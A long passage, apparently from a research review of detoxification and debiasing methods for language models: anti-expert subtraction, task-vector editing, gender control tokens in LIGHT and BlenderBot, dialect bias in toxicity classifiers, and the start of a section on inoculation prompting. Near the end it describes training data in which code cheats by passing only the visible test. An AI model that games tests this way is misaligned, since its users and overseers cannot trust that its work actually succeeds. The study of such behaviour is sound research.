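They also suspect that training on biased text helps a model debias itself. Their evidence comes from a test of how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, where the ideal is 50 per cent. Self-debiasing lowered the figure from 65.5 to 58.8 per cent for RoBERTa, which had trained on web text, and from 59.7 to 56.4 per cent for the large version of BERT, which had trained on Wikipedia and books. RoBERTa's figure fell more, but it started further from 50 and was still the more biased model afterwards. In Li and colleagues'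 4chan experiments, by contrast, the model trained on more toxic text was often the less toxic one after correction.

### Subtracting in the weights

The subtraction can also happen once, before anyone uses the model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and recorded how far each parameter moved. They call the list of changes a task vector:

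τ = θ(toxic) − θ(original)

The edited model has the parameters θ(original) − λτ. If toxic training moves a parameter from 0.50 to 0.56 and λ is 0.5, the edited value is 0.47. Moving the parameters in the opposite direction from toxic training is meant to make the model less toxic, but this isn't guaranteed, because a network's output isn't a simple sum of its parameters.

Ilharco and colleagues scored 1,000 texts from each model with Detoxify and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

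| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely (gradient ascent) | 0.0% | Over 10 billion |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, destroyed the model. Subtracting the vector avoided this because the fine-tuning used ordinary training and λ limited the size of the edit.

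The comparison with non-toxic fine-tuning resembles the one between marking and filtering. Subtracting a model trained on toxic comments reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning on clean comments from the same collection. The difference was only 8 toxic texts compared with 18, which is near the limit of what chance could explain. Both models' pretraining data also included toxic web text, so the result applies to repairing such a model and can't show whether a model trained without that text would have done as well.

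### What later work has changed

Plain weight subtraction has not worked well on a larger model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that it failed to reduce toxicity effectively in Meta's Llama-2-7B (2023) without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper's explanation is that a toxic vector also contains changes that fine-tuning on other text would produce. Subtracting only the part of the vector not shared with those of seven unrelated models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels, did little harm. The clean expert in Liu and colleagues' method serves a similar purpose.

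*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) found that in Qwen3, a more recent model from Alibaba, the same internal vector can make text more or less toxic depending on whether its activation is positive or negative, so deleting individual "toxic" vectors is unreliable. It proposes removing a whole set of directions from the weights instead. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) estimates one vector from toxic text and subtracts it from the activations at a single layer as the model writes, leaving the weights unchanged. This reduced toxicity while largely preserving the quality of the text, and it needs no second model.

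Prompted anti-experts have stayed in use more than trained ones. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the reference model in current contrastive decoding is often the base model itself, given a "reverse prompt" that invites bad behaviour, much as Schick and colleagues proposed. More capable models follow such prompts more reliably, and a developer doesn't have to train and store a toxic model.

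Other researchers use the subtraction to produce training text. In *UniDetox* (2025), GPT-2 XL generates text while a toxic version of it supplies the penalty, and other models then train on that text. Subtracting during generation requires an anti-expert with the same vocabulary as the main model, and a task vector requires the same architecture. Generated text has neither restriction, so the same text can train many models. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) cleans the corpus itself. A model rewrites each toxic passage while a small toxic model identifies the tokens to suppress. The procedure generates several rewrites and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity, measured by Detoxify, and closeness to the original meaning. This is a gentler form of filtering because it replaces toxic passages instead of deleting them, and the finished model never trains on the originals.

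### Compared with marking the training text

Subtraction during generation suits a developer who can't afford another pretraining run or whose definition of harm may change. Replacing a small anti-expert takes minutes or hours, whereas changing the tags in a corpus requires retraining the main model. The anti-expert depends on its labels, so if they mistake a dialect for toxic text, subtraction can steer the main model away from that dialect.

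Subtraction requires extra computation for every generated token. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds to write a 20-token continuation on its own, 0.186 seconds with a small expert and anti-expert, and 0.334 seconds with large ones. GeDi took 0.276 seconds. The relative slowdown would be smaller for a small anti-expert paired with a much larger main model. Self-debiasing needs an extra run of the full model for each kind of harm, so avoiding six kinds takes seven runs per token. A control token adds almost no computation, since the model only has to process one more token.

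Subtraction during generation also protects only the system that performs it. Anyone who downloads the main model and runs it alone gets the original toxicity probability of 0.520. Tagged models have a milder form of this weakness, since Prabhumoye and colleagues' marked models lost most of their advantage over the unmarked ones when the prompt lacked the label. Edits to the weights, like the effects of filtering, stay in the published file.

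The toxic model is itself a hazard. Liu and colleagues warn that the same technique could generate hateful text, which requires only reversing the sign of α. A tagged model can also generate such text when given the "bad" token, but an anti-expert is a separate file, so a company can publish the main model and keep the anti-expert private.

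## Control tokens for gender balance in dialogue

A developer can mark toxic text one sentence at a time, because an insult is bad on its own. Gender bias, however, is often an imbalance across many sentences that are harmless individually, as in a set of stories with four kings for every queen. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) used control tokens to correct this kind of imbalance in a chatbot, and compared the tokens with two ways of changing the training data.

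### An imbalance made of harmless sentences

The data came from LIGHT, a text adventure game set in a medieval fantasy world. Crowdworkers wrote the characters, each with a short description called a persona, and then paired up to write conversations in character.

Dinan and colleagues counted gendered words, such as "king" and "she", in six collections of dialogue. In LIGHT, 73 per cent of these words were male, the highest share of the six. The share was 70 per cent in Reddit conversations and 50 per cent in ConvAI2, which, like LIGHT, was crowdsourced. LIGHT had 258 male characters, 159 female ones and 1,460 with no stated gender. Its personas mentioned men nearly three times as often as women.

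Three annotators checked each persona for offensive content, and only about 2 per cent of the personas drew an objection from any annotator. Nobody objected to a village woman who spends her days washing clothes and cleaning the house. The bias appears only when many of the female characters resemble her.

This makes filtering awkward. In the test data, 27 per cent of replies contained male words but no female ones, and 8 per cent contained female words but no male ones. To make the two groups equal in size, a developer would have to delete 72 per cent of the male-only replies, about a fifth of all the text, even though the deleted replies would be no worse than those kept.

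### The four bins

Dinan and colleagues sorted every reply into one of four bins, using published lists of gendered words. The examples here are invented.

| Bin | Female words | Male words | Share of test replies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | No | 60.7% | The shop is closed. |
| Male | No | Yes | 27.2% | The king is coming. |
| Female | Yes | No | 7.6% | Ask the queen. |
| Mixed | Yes | Yes | 4.6% | The king and queen are here. |

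During training, a program adds the bin's token to the end of the conversation so far, and the model learns to write the reply that follows. When the model generates replies after training, the developer chooses the token, as in other conditional training. The model was pretrained on 2.2 billion Reddit comments without control tokens, so the tokens appeared only in fine-tuning.

None of the bins marks bad text. A reply with male words is fine, and a model that never wrote one could not play a king well. The developer wants to balance gendered words across thousands of replies, but each token describes only one reply.

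### Swapped words and new dialogues

The simplest alternative was to copy the dialogues and swap each gendered word in the copy for its counterpart, so that "grandmother" became "grandfather". This balances the words on the list but can produce ungrammatical sentences.

The other alternative was to collect better data. Crowdworkers rewrote existing personas with the genders reversed and invented new characters. Dinan and colleagues asked them to avoid stereotypes, but the workers created three times as many male characters as female ones, and the researchers left the new male ones out. Other crowdworkers then wrote 507 new dialogues, which added about 6 per cent to the data.

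Dinan and colleagues tested the models' replies to unseen LIGHT conversations and grouped the results by the bin of the human reply. Word overlap measures how closely a model's replies match the human ones, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Gendered words, human reply neutral | Male share of these, human reply neutral | Male share, human reply female | Word overlap, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.37% | 88% | 78% | 11.4 |
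| Swapped words | 0.88% | 71% | 56% | 11.6 |
| New dialogues | 2.76% | 82% | 72% | 10.4 |
| Control tokens | 0.14% | 69% | 3% | 11.4 |
| All three | 0.14% | 64% | 7% | 12.0 |

The ordinary model exaggerated the imbalance in its data. If the four bins are weighted by size and replies are assumed to be of similar length, about 88 per cent of its gendered words were male, compared with about 74 per cent in the human replies. Beam search, which Dinan and colleagues used for decoding, may be partly responsible because it favours the most probable text. For example, if "king" has a probability of 0.7 and "queen" 0.3 wherever one of them must appear, a model that always picks the more probable word writes only "king".

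The figures for the tokens are inflated because the test gave the model the token for the human reply's bin. Being told, for example, that the next reply contains female words but no male ones makes the task easier, and the other models got no such hint. The result shows that the model follows the token, but not that its output is balanced. With the same weighting, about 77 per cent of the tagged model's gendered words were male, as were about 75 per cent for the model with all three remedies. Both models followed the tokens and so reproduced the imbalance in the human dialogue. Word swapping, with no hint, reduced the share to about 68 per cent.

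Dinan and colleagues seem to have had two goals, and a model can't achieve both in LIGHT. They credit the tagged models with a gender ratio close to that of the human replies, but in the version of the paper published in 2020 they also describe a male share closer to 50 per cent as better.

### Choosing the token in use

A fairer test is to use the same token for every reply, as a developer who didn't know the right answer would have to do. Dinan and colleagues ran this test on the model that combined all three remedies. The middle columns cover conversations in which the human reply was neutral.

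| Token | Gendered words | Male share | Word overlap, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 2.4% | 88% | 11.4 |
| Neutral | 0.1% | 64% | 11.6 |
| Male | 6.5% | 98% | 10.6 |
| Female | 4.8% | 12% | 10.6 |
| Mixed | 9.5% | 53% | 9.8 |

The tokens control word choice very well, but none of them produces natural, balanced conversation. With the mixed token, the model uses male and female words almost equally, but it uses four times as many gendered words as the ordinary model. With the neutral token, it uses almost no gendered words, and most of those it does use are still male.

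A developer could instead draw the token at random for each reply. Choosing the male and female tokens equally often would still make about 61 per cent of the gendered words male, because replies after the male token contain more gendered words. Choosing the male token 37 per cent of the time would bring the share to about half. Dinan and colleagues didn't try this, and a random token would sometimes fit the conversation poorly.

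Dinan and colleagues used the neutral token for the human evaluation. People who compared conversations from the combined model and the ordinary one found the speaker's gender harder to guess with the combined model, and found the two equally engaging. The researchers asked about the speaker's gender because this worked better than asking about sexism directly, but a speaker whose gender is hard to guess can still voice a stereotype.

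A safety classifier rated 10.4 per cent of the combined model's replies offensive, compared with 14.3 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.0 per cent for the human replies. Neither this result nor the human evaluation separates the effect of the tokens from that of the other two remedies.

Eaton and Naghavi (2022) repeated the experiment in *Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"*, and the tokens worked again. When the human reply had only female words, less than 5 per cent of the tagged model's gendered words were male. The ordinary model's male share in those conversations was about 42 per cent, compared with 78 per cent in the original experiment. When the human reply had only male words, the ordinary model's male share was about 52 per cent, compared with 90 per cent originally. The replication used smaller training batches, among other differences, and doesn't establish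 what caused the gap. The evidence that tokens control word choice is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exaggerated imbalance they were meant to correct.

### Safety, style and gender tokens in BlenderBot

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, tested several ways to make BlenderBot less offensive, including three kinds of control token. One marked a reply as "safe" or "unsafe" according to a classifier, another named its style, such as "calm" or "hostile", and the third was Dinan and colleagues' gender bin.

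They trained models with 400 million parameters from scratch on Reddit conversations, some with safety or style tokens and one on filtered text. They then had the models reply to other Reddit conversations and measured how many of the replies a safety classifier flagged.

| Model or token | Replies flagged |
|---|---|
| No safety measure | 15.9% |
| Filtered training text | 5.8% |
| "Safe" token | 6.1% |
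| "Calm" token | 3.8% |
| "Unsafe" token | 74.4% |
| "Hostile" token | 81.4% |

The filter and the "safe" token gave nearly the same result. If each model answered 2,000 conversations, the usual number in this work, the gap is about six replies. The Bayes argument predicts this when the label and the filter apply similar standards, which they didn't in Korbak and colleagues' experiment. The standards weren't identical here either, because the filter removed an exchange if either the reply or the conversation before it was offensive, which left 70 per cent of the data, while the token depended only on the reply. Still, this experiment compared marking directly with filtering in pretraining, and marking had no advantage.

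The "calm" token did better than "safe" on ordinary Reddit conversations but didn't help when people were trying to provoke the model. In those conversations, human judges considered 60 per cent of replies acceptable with the "calm" token and 21 per cent with the "hostile" token, compared with 62 per cent for a similar model without a style token. Xu and colleagues called their results on style and safety tokens inconclusive.

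Xu and colleagues also added tokens while fine-tuning the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. The "safe" token lowered the share of flagged replies to Reddit conversations only from 10.0 to 8.0 per cent, perhaps because the fine-tuning data contained few unsafe replies. The neutral gender token lowered it to 5.3 per cent, although it was not designed for safety. They note that offensive remarks about women are more likely than those about men to contain gendered words or swearing, so avoiding gendered words may help the model avoid some offensive remarks. The neutral token may also make the model less likely to talk about people at all.

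The gender token did not measurably reduce engagement. When people chose which chatbot they would rather have a long conversation with, they split evenly between the model with the neutral token and the original. Perplexity rose from 8.8 to 9.7. In hostile conversations, the token made almost no difference to the share of acceptable replies, which was 55.6 per cent, compared with 55.0 for the original. A separate classifier that blocked unsafe messages raised the figure to 94.4 per cent, also without a significant loss of engagement.

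Xu and colleagues recommend adding gender control to any model, but in their results the neutral token reduces the amount of gendered language more than it reduces the imbalance. The table appears to give, for each kind of gendered word, the share of replies that contain at least one.

| Conversations | Token | Male words | Female words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | None | 10.4% | 2.7% |
| Reddit | Neutral | 4.4% | 1.5% |
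| ConvAI2 | None | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| ConvAI2 | Neutral | 0.8% | 1.6% |

On Reddit, male words were nearly four times as common as female ones without the token and still about three times as common with it. On ConvAI2, the original model was already balanced, and with the token it used female words twice as often as male ones.

### What word counts miss

Dinan and colleagues point out that their word lists omit "hag" and "wench", both common in LIGHT. Xu and colleagues add that a fixed list covers only words that are explicitly male or female.

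A longer list of gendered words would still miss sexist text that contains none. In one LIGHT persona that Dinan and colleagues considered sexist, a girl says "I regularly clean and cook dinner". In a conversation, this sentence would get the neutral token because it has no gendered words, and a model could learn to produce it when given that token. Swapping gendered words would also leave it unchanged. "The queen won the battle" would get the female token, although it goes against a stereotype.

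Later surveys of bias measures make similar distinctions. *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) separates how often a model mentions each group from the stereotypes it associates with that group. A model could mention men and women equally often and still make every doctor a man. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) calls measures based on word lists too coarse, because a biased statement can consist entirely of harmless words.

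Word counts also depend on the decoding method, which is how the model chooses each next word. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022) counted negative words in text about different groups while changing only how many of the likeliest next words the model could sample from. At the narrowest setting, 0.34 per cent of the words that GPT-Neo, an open model, wrote about Christians were negative, compared with 2.26 per cent for atheists. At the widest, the figures were 1.67 and 2.63 per cent, so the gap halved. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) summarises results from other researchers showing that changing the sampling temperature could even reverse the direction of a bias. Dinan and colleagues used one decoding method throughout, so their comparison between models is fair, but another method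 might have given different male shares.

Some newer tests compare the probabilities of whole sentences. *EuroGEST* (2025) covers sixteen gender stereotypes and measures whether a model gives the stereotyped version of a sentence a higher probability than its opposite. This could detect a link between women and cooking that a word count misses, but according to the paper it measures only those stereotypes, not gender bias as a whole. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) instead uses test sentences that contain a gendered pronoun but are meant to be free of stereotypes.

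*Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (2020) argues that some debiasing methods make a chatbot's conversation less varied by pushing it towards similar replies for both genders.

Dinan and colleagues suggest that a classifier for sexism or bias could supply the labels for control tokens instead of word lists. The classifier would have to consider who is speaking as well as the reply, because "I regularly clean and cook dinner" means something different from a girl in a medieval village than from a ship's cook. Even then, it would judge one reply at a time, so it could fail to mark any reply from a village where every girl cooks and every boy fights.

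## When the toxicity labels are wrong about dialects and identity terms

Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless sentences, especially those that mention certain groups or use the African American English (AAE) dialect. A developer who uses these flags to mark a corpus passes the mistakes on to the model.

### How a classifier learns to flag "gay"

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to skewed training data. Their classifier at Jigsaw had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and early versions gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. About 9.6 per cent of the comments in their test sample were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives a rough chance that a comment containing the word was toxic:

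p(toxic | "gay") = 3% × 9.6% / 0.5% ≈ 58%

The same calculation gives about 19 per cent for "Muslim" and 9 per cent for "atheist". A classifier that has seen few harmless uses of "gay" can therefore predict the labels fairly well by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers predicted that "Some people are gay" was toxic and "Some people are straight" was not.

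### Annotators who don't know the dialect

Dialect causes labelling errors even when a sentence names no group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 per cent and "I saw him yesterday" 6 per cent. Speakers of African American English understand both sentences as harmless. Some communities have also reclaimed words such as "queer" that remain offensive when outsiders use them, and annotators who see only the text can't tell who is speaking.

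Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They used a separate model to estimate whether each tweet was in AAE or in "white-aligned" English, which uses words more typical of white users. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly applied its most common toxic label.

| Training collection | Wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
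| 25,000 tweets, found with a list of hate terms | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier's overall accuracy hid the problem, because it was higher on AAE tweets (94.3 per cent) than on white-aligned ones (87.5 per cent). Given its 5.7 per cent error rate and 46.3 per cent false-positive rate on AAE tweets, at most about 12 per cent of those tweets can have been non-offensive according to the annotators (5.7 / 46.3). The classifier was accurate on AAE because it labelled nearly all the tweets offensive. It labelled 7.9 per cent of the toxic white-aligned tweets harmless, compared with 1.1 per cent of the toxic AAE tweets.

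These rates treat the annotators' labels as correct. If annotators had mislabelled harmless AAE tweets, the true error rate would be higher. The pattern extends beyond two datasets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets.

### Audits of newer classifiers

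More recent audits still find both kinds of error. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard American English tweets through toxic-bert, an older classifier from Unitary. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard American English, and the average "identity hate" score was nearly nine times as high for AAE. The classifier flagged more AAE tweets at almost every threshold. But Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and relied on a model to identify the dialect. The audit also didn't cover Unitary's newer Detoxify library, which Korbak and colleagues used.

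*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 audit that sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. Half the texts in each test set were hateful or toxic. The test sets included Civil Comments, which has long comments, HateXplain, which has short posts, and ToxiGen, which has implicit hate, much of it machine-written.

| Service | Harmless texts flagged, Civil Comments | Harmless texts flagged, HateXplain | Hateful texts missed, ToxiGen |
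|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 75.4% |

Perspective's false alarm rate ranged from 3 to 42 per cent depending on the kind of text, so a low rate on one kind is little evidence of a low rate on another. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on identity words such as "black" and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech. Their audit covered target groups and didn't measure errors on AAE separately.

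### How the errors enter a tagged corpus

Suppose a corpus has 900 sentences in standard English and 100 in a dialect, and a tenth of each group is toxic. A classifier catches all the toxic sentences, but it also flags 10 per cent of the harmless standard sentences and 40 per cent of the harmless dialect ones. The developer tags every flagged sentence as toxic.

| Text | Standard sentences | Dialect sentences | Dialect share |
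|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| After "good" | 729 | 54 | 6.9% |
| After "bad" | 171 | 46 | 21.2% |

A model that learned this corpus perfectly would produce the dialect about 31 per cent less often after the "good" token than it appears in the corpus as a whole, and about twice as often after the "bad" token. Yet dialect speakers were no more abusive than anyone else, and 36 of the 46 dialect sentences with the "bad" token are harmless.

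A strict threshold can reduce a dialect's share of the accepted text further, even as the error rates look more equal. Korbak and colleagues gave the "good" token to only about 5 per cent of sentences. If 6 per cent of standard sentences and 1.5 per cent of dialect sentences pass such a test, the rejection rates are 94 and 98.5 per cent, which look nearly equal. But in a sample of 900 standard and 100 dialect sentences, 54 standard sentences and an average of 1.5 dialect ones pass, so the dialect's share falls from 10 to 2.7 per cent. With a strict label, a developer should compare how much of each dialect passes, since the false-alarm rates will be high for all of them.

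### Measured losses for dialects and groups

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, looked for this kind of damage in GPT-2 Medium. They are a different team from the Xu and colleagues who tested BlenderBot. They tried four detoxification methods: further training on non-toxic comments, GeDi, steering the model's internal state with a toxicity classifier, and generating ten outputs and keeping the least toxic. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in AAE, on versions of those tweets in white-aligned English, and on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

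Steering the model's internal state multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity terms. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and strong GeDi steering raised that ratio to nearly 400. Some of the general rise in perplexity probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets, but that mismatch doesn't explain why the gap between the dialects widened as the steering got stronger.

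Crowdworkers also compared each method's continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with the original GPT-2's. With all four methods, the continuations stayed on topic less well after AAE prompts than after white-aligned ones.

Of these results, GeDi's is the closest to a test of control tokens, because GeDi steers with a model trained on tagged text. In the invented corpus, GeDi's formula would give a dialect sentence about a 25 per cent chance of being good and a standard one 54 per cent, so GeDi would steer away from the dialect. Xu and colleagues expect models that write after control tokens to have the same bias because the labels are shared, but they didn't test this.

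*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* provides direct evidence on deleting text before pretraining. The DeepMind researchers trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and others on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. The strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.05, which left 22 per cent of the documents. They measured loss, the average negative log probability per token, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

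The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, it raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The unfiltered model had a higher loss on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones, 5.53 compared with 4.77, and filtering widened the gap. Only 0.07 per cent of C4's documents were in AAE, so any large cut in the corpus might hurt predictions of AAE more. Training on a random 22 per cent of C4 would show how much of the damage came from filtering by Perspective score rather than from shrinking the corpus.

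Loss can also understate the damage. The DeepMind researchers proved that if a filter on finished outputs accepts at least a share ε of them, it can't raise the loss on a text of n tokens by more than −ln(ε) / n per token. A classifier could reject half of all outputs, including every one about female actors, and average loss would barely change if the developer kept the best of several attempts. In the invented corpus, if the false flags fall evenly across the dialect, each dialect sentence keeps 69 per cent of its former probability after the "good" token. The model would write the dialect almost a third less often, but the loss on a 20-token dialect sentence would rise by only −ln(0.69) / 20, or about 0.02, per token.

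### Where automatic and human ratings part

The same researchers gave their models prompts in both dialects. The first two result columns show Perspective's toxicity probability over 25 attempts, and the last two show the average human rating from 0 to 1.

| Model | Perspective, AAE | Perspective, white-aligned | Human raters, AAE | Human raters, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
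| Strictest filter | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Filtering reduced toxicity in both Perspective's scores and human ratings, so the improvement was real. The gap between dialects appeared only in Perspective's scores. However, each figure from the human ratings was based on 100 samples, so a small gap could have gone unnoticed.

Perspective became less reliable as the models improved. For the most strongly detoxified models, human raters judged most of the outputs that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2 per cent of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5. A developer who kept lowering the automatic score might mainly teach the model to avoid that word. The risk is greater when the same classifier labels the training data and grades the model's outputs, as in Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiment, because a model that avoids a dialect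 then gets a lower toxicity score.

### What filters remove from web text

After their survey of technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on web pages collected in August 2024. They identified about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of five samples and counted how many each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

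| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene-word list, used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| FastText classifier, used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective, above 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
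| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed women at least as often as men of the same origin, and usually more often. The two quality filters at the bottom removed men more often, but they kept most of the text that the other filters flagged.

These figures count all removals, including correct ones. Among Western women, the toxicity filters removed mentions of pornographic actors most often, so part of the difference reflects the subject of the pages. But some removals were wrong, since the hate-word list's most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white". The benchmark measures mentions of named people, so it can't show what happened to text written in a dialect.

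The choice of classifier also changes which sentences get marked as bad. The profanity-check tool flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. If two developers tagged the same corpus, one with each tool, they would teach their models quite different distinctions.

### One false positive under four treatments

"I saw his ass yesterday" would fail almost any toxicity threshold. What the model then learns depends on how the developer handles the flag.

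| Treatment | Effect of the false positive | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The model never trains on the sentence and predicts the dialect less well | Measured by the DeepMind researchers |
| "Bad" token | The model learns the sentence but writes fewer like it after "good" | Inferred from Bayes' rule, with indirect support from GeDi |
| Unlikelihood loss | The model learns to avoid the sentence's words and grammar | Inferred from the loss |
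| Written comment | The model learns the sentence as usual, along with a remark that may call it harmless | Inferred from Minder and colleagues' method |

Tagging should preserve more knowledge of the dialect than deletion does, because the model still trains on all 100 dialect sentences in the example. The model should therefore better understand a user who writes in the dialect. But after the "good" token, it would use the dialect as little as a filtered model would.

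The penalty could do more harm than either. Suppose each of the 100 dialect sentences contains the same context, and one dialect form always follows it. A model trained on the 54 unflagged sentences learns to give that form a probability of 1, just as if it had seen all 100. With the penalty at full weight, 54 sentences raise the probability p and 46 lower it, so training minimises

−54 log p − 46 log(1 − p)

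The minimum is at p = 0.54. For a comparable form in standard English, with 729 unflagged sentences and 171 flagged ones, p would be 0.81. Deletion makes the dialect rarer, while the penalty also makes the model assign lower probabilities to the dialect's grammatical forms. Korbak and colleagues' penalised model predicted ordinary words poorly, which fits this account, although they didn't test dialects.

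A model that writes comments on flagged text can describe a wrongly flagged sentence as harmless. But if it shares the classifier's bias against a dialect, the assistant trained on its comments could learn to disapprove, in the first person, of how some of its users speak.

### Correcting the labels

Dixon and colleagues tested the most direct remedy for identity terms, adding harmless examples. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the over-flagged terms, choosing passages of the lengths at which each term was out of balance. To measure bias, they filled templates such as "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything" with different terms and added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. Over ten training runs for each version, the total fell from 74.1 to 52.9. With the same number of random passages instead, it was 77.7, so the improvement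 came from the balance of the new text rather than its amount. General accuracy hardly changed. But the remedy removed less than a third of the disparity, and it requires someone to list the terms first.

Sap and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets. They told some annotators the tweet's likely dialect or encouraged them to consider the author's likely race.

| Information given to annotators | AAE ratings of "could offend someone" | AAE ratings of "offends me" |
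|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the first rating, but only information about race significantly reduced the second. Three quarters of the annotators who reported their race were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment measured ratings, so it doesn't show how much fairer a classifier trained on them would be.

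Before tagging, a developer can also have speakers of each dialect rate a sample of its sentences, then compare how many of the harmless ones pass the threshold. In the invented corpus, a separate threshold that flagged only 10 per cent of the harmless dialect sentences would bring the dialect back to 10 per cent of the "good" text, provided it still caught the toxic ones. One shared threshold is unlikely to achieve this, given the gap Ghimire found at nearly every setting.

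The evidence for such checks is indirect. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one about 83 per cent of the time, but it classified only 62 per cent of texts correctly at the threshold Hartmann and colleagues used, so a better threshold could recover some accuracy. They recommend that providers give clearer guidance on setting thresholds, and they report that Jigsaw advises human oversight. Their audit didn't test either measure. The choice of raters also matters. The DeepMind researchers didn't tell their raters about dialect or race, and they acknowledge that some may not have known that African Americans use certain offensive words harmlessly among themselves.

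## Asking for bad behaviour during fine-tuning so that it is not learned as a default

Tags and penalties rely on labels for individual texts or tokens, and classifiers often get these labels wrong. Inoculation prompting needs only a description of the bad behaviour. A developer who fine-tunes a model on examples containing that behaviour adds an instruction asking for it, trains as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method independently, in papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*.

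In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programming solutions that cheat. Each problem comes with one visible test, and the solution returns the answer that this test expects. When these solutions follow a normal request for code, they teach the model to cheat. Wichers and colleagues added an instruction to write code that passes the given test and fails on other inputs, so that the cheating solution was a correct response.

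### Withdrawing the bad label

With control tokens, the developer supplies the "good" label when the model is in use. With inoculation prompting, the developer withdraws the bad one.

| | Control tokens | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Good and bad text, each with its own token | Often only bad examples, all with a request for the fault |
| In use | The developer adds the "good" token | The developer removes the request |
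| Where the good behaviour comes from | The good text in the corpus | Mostly the model's earlier training |

The difference in the last row matters because an inoculated model may see no good examples during fine-tuning. Without the request, it has to fall back on what it did before fine-tuning, so the method needs a model that already behaves fairly well. As with control tokens, the bad label still works after training, so anyone who repeats the request can bring the behaviour back.

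### Why a request might protect the default

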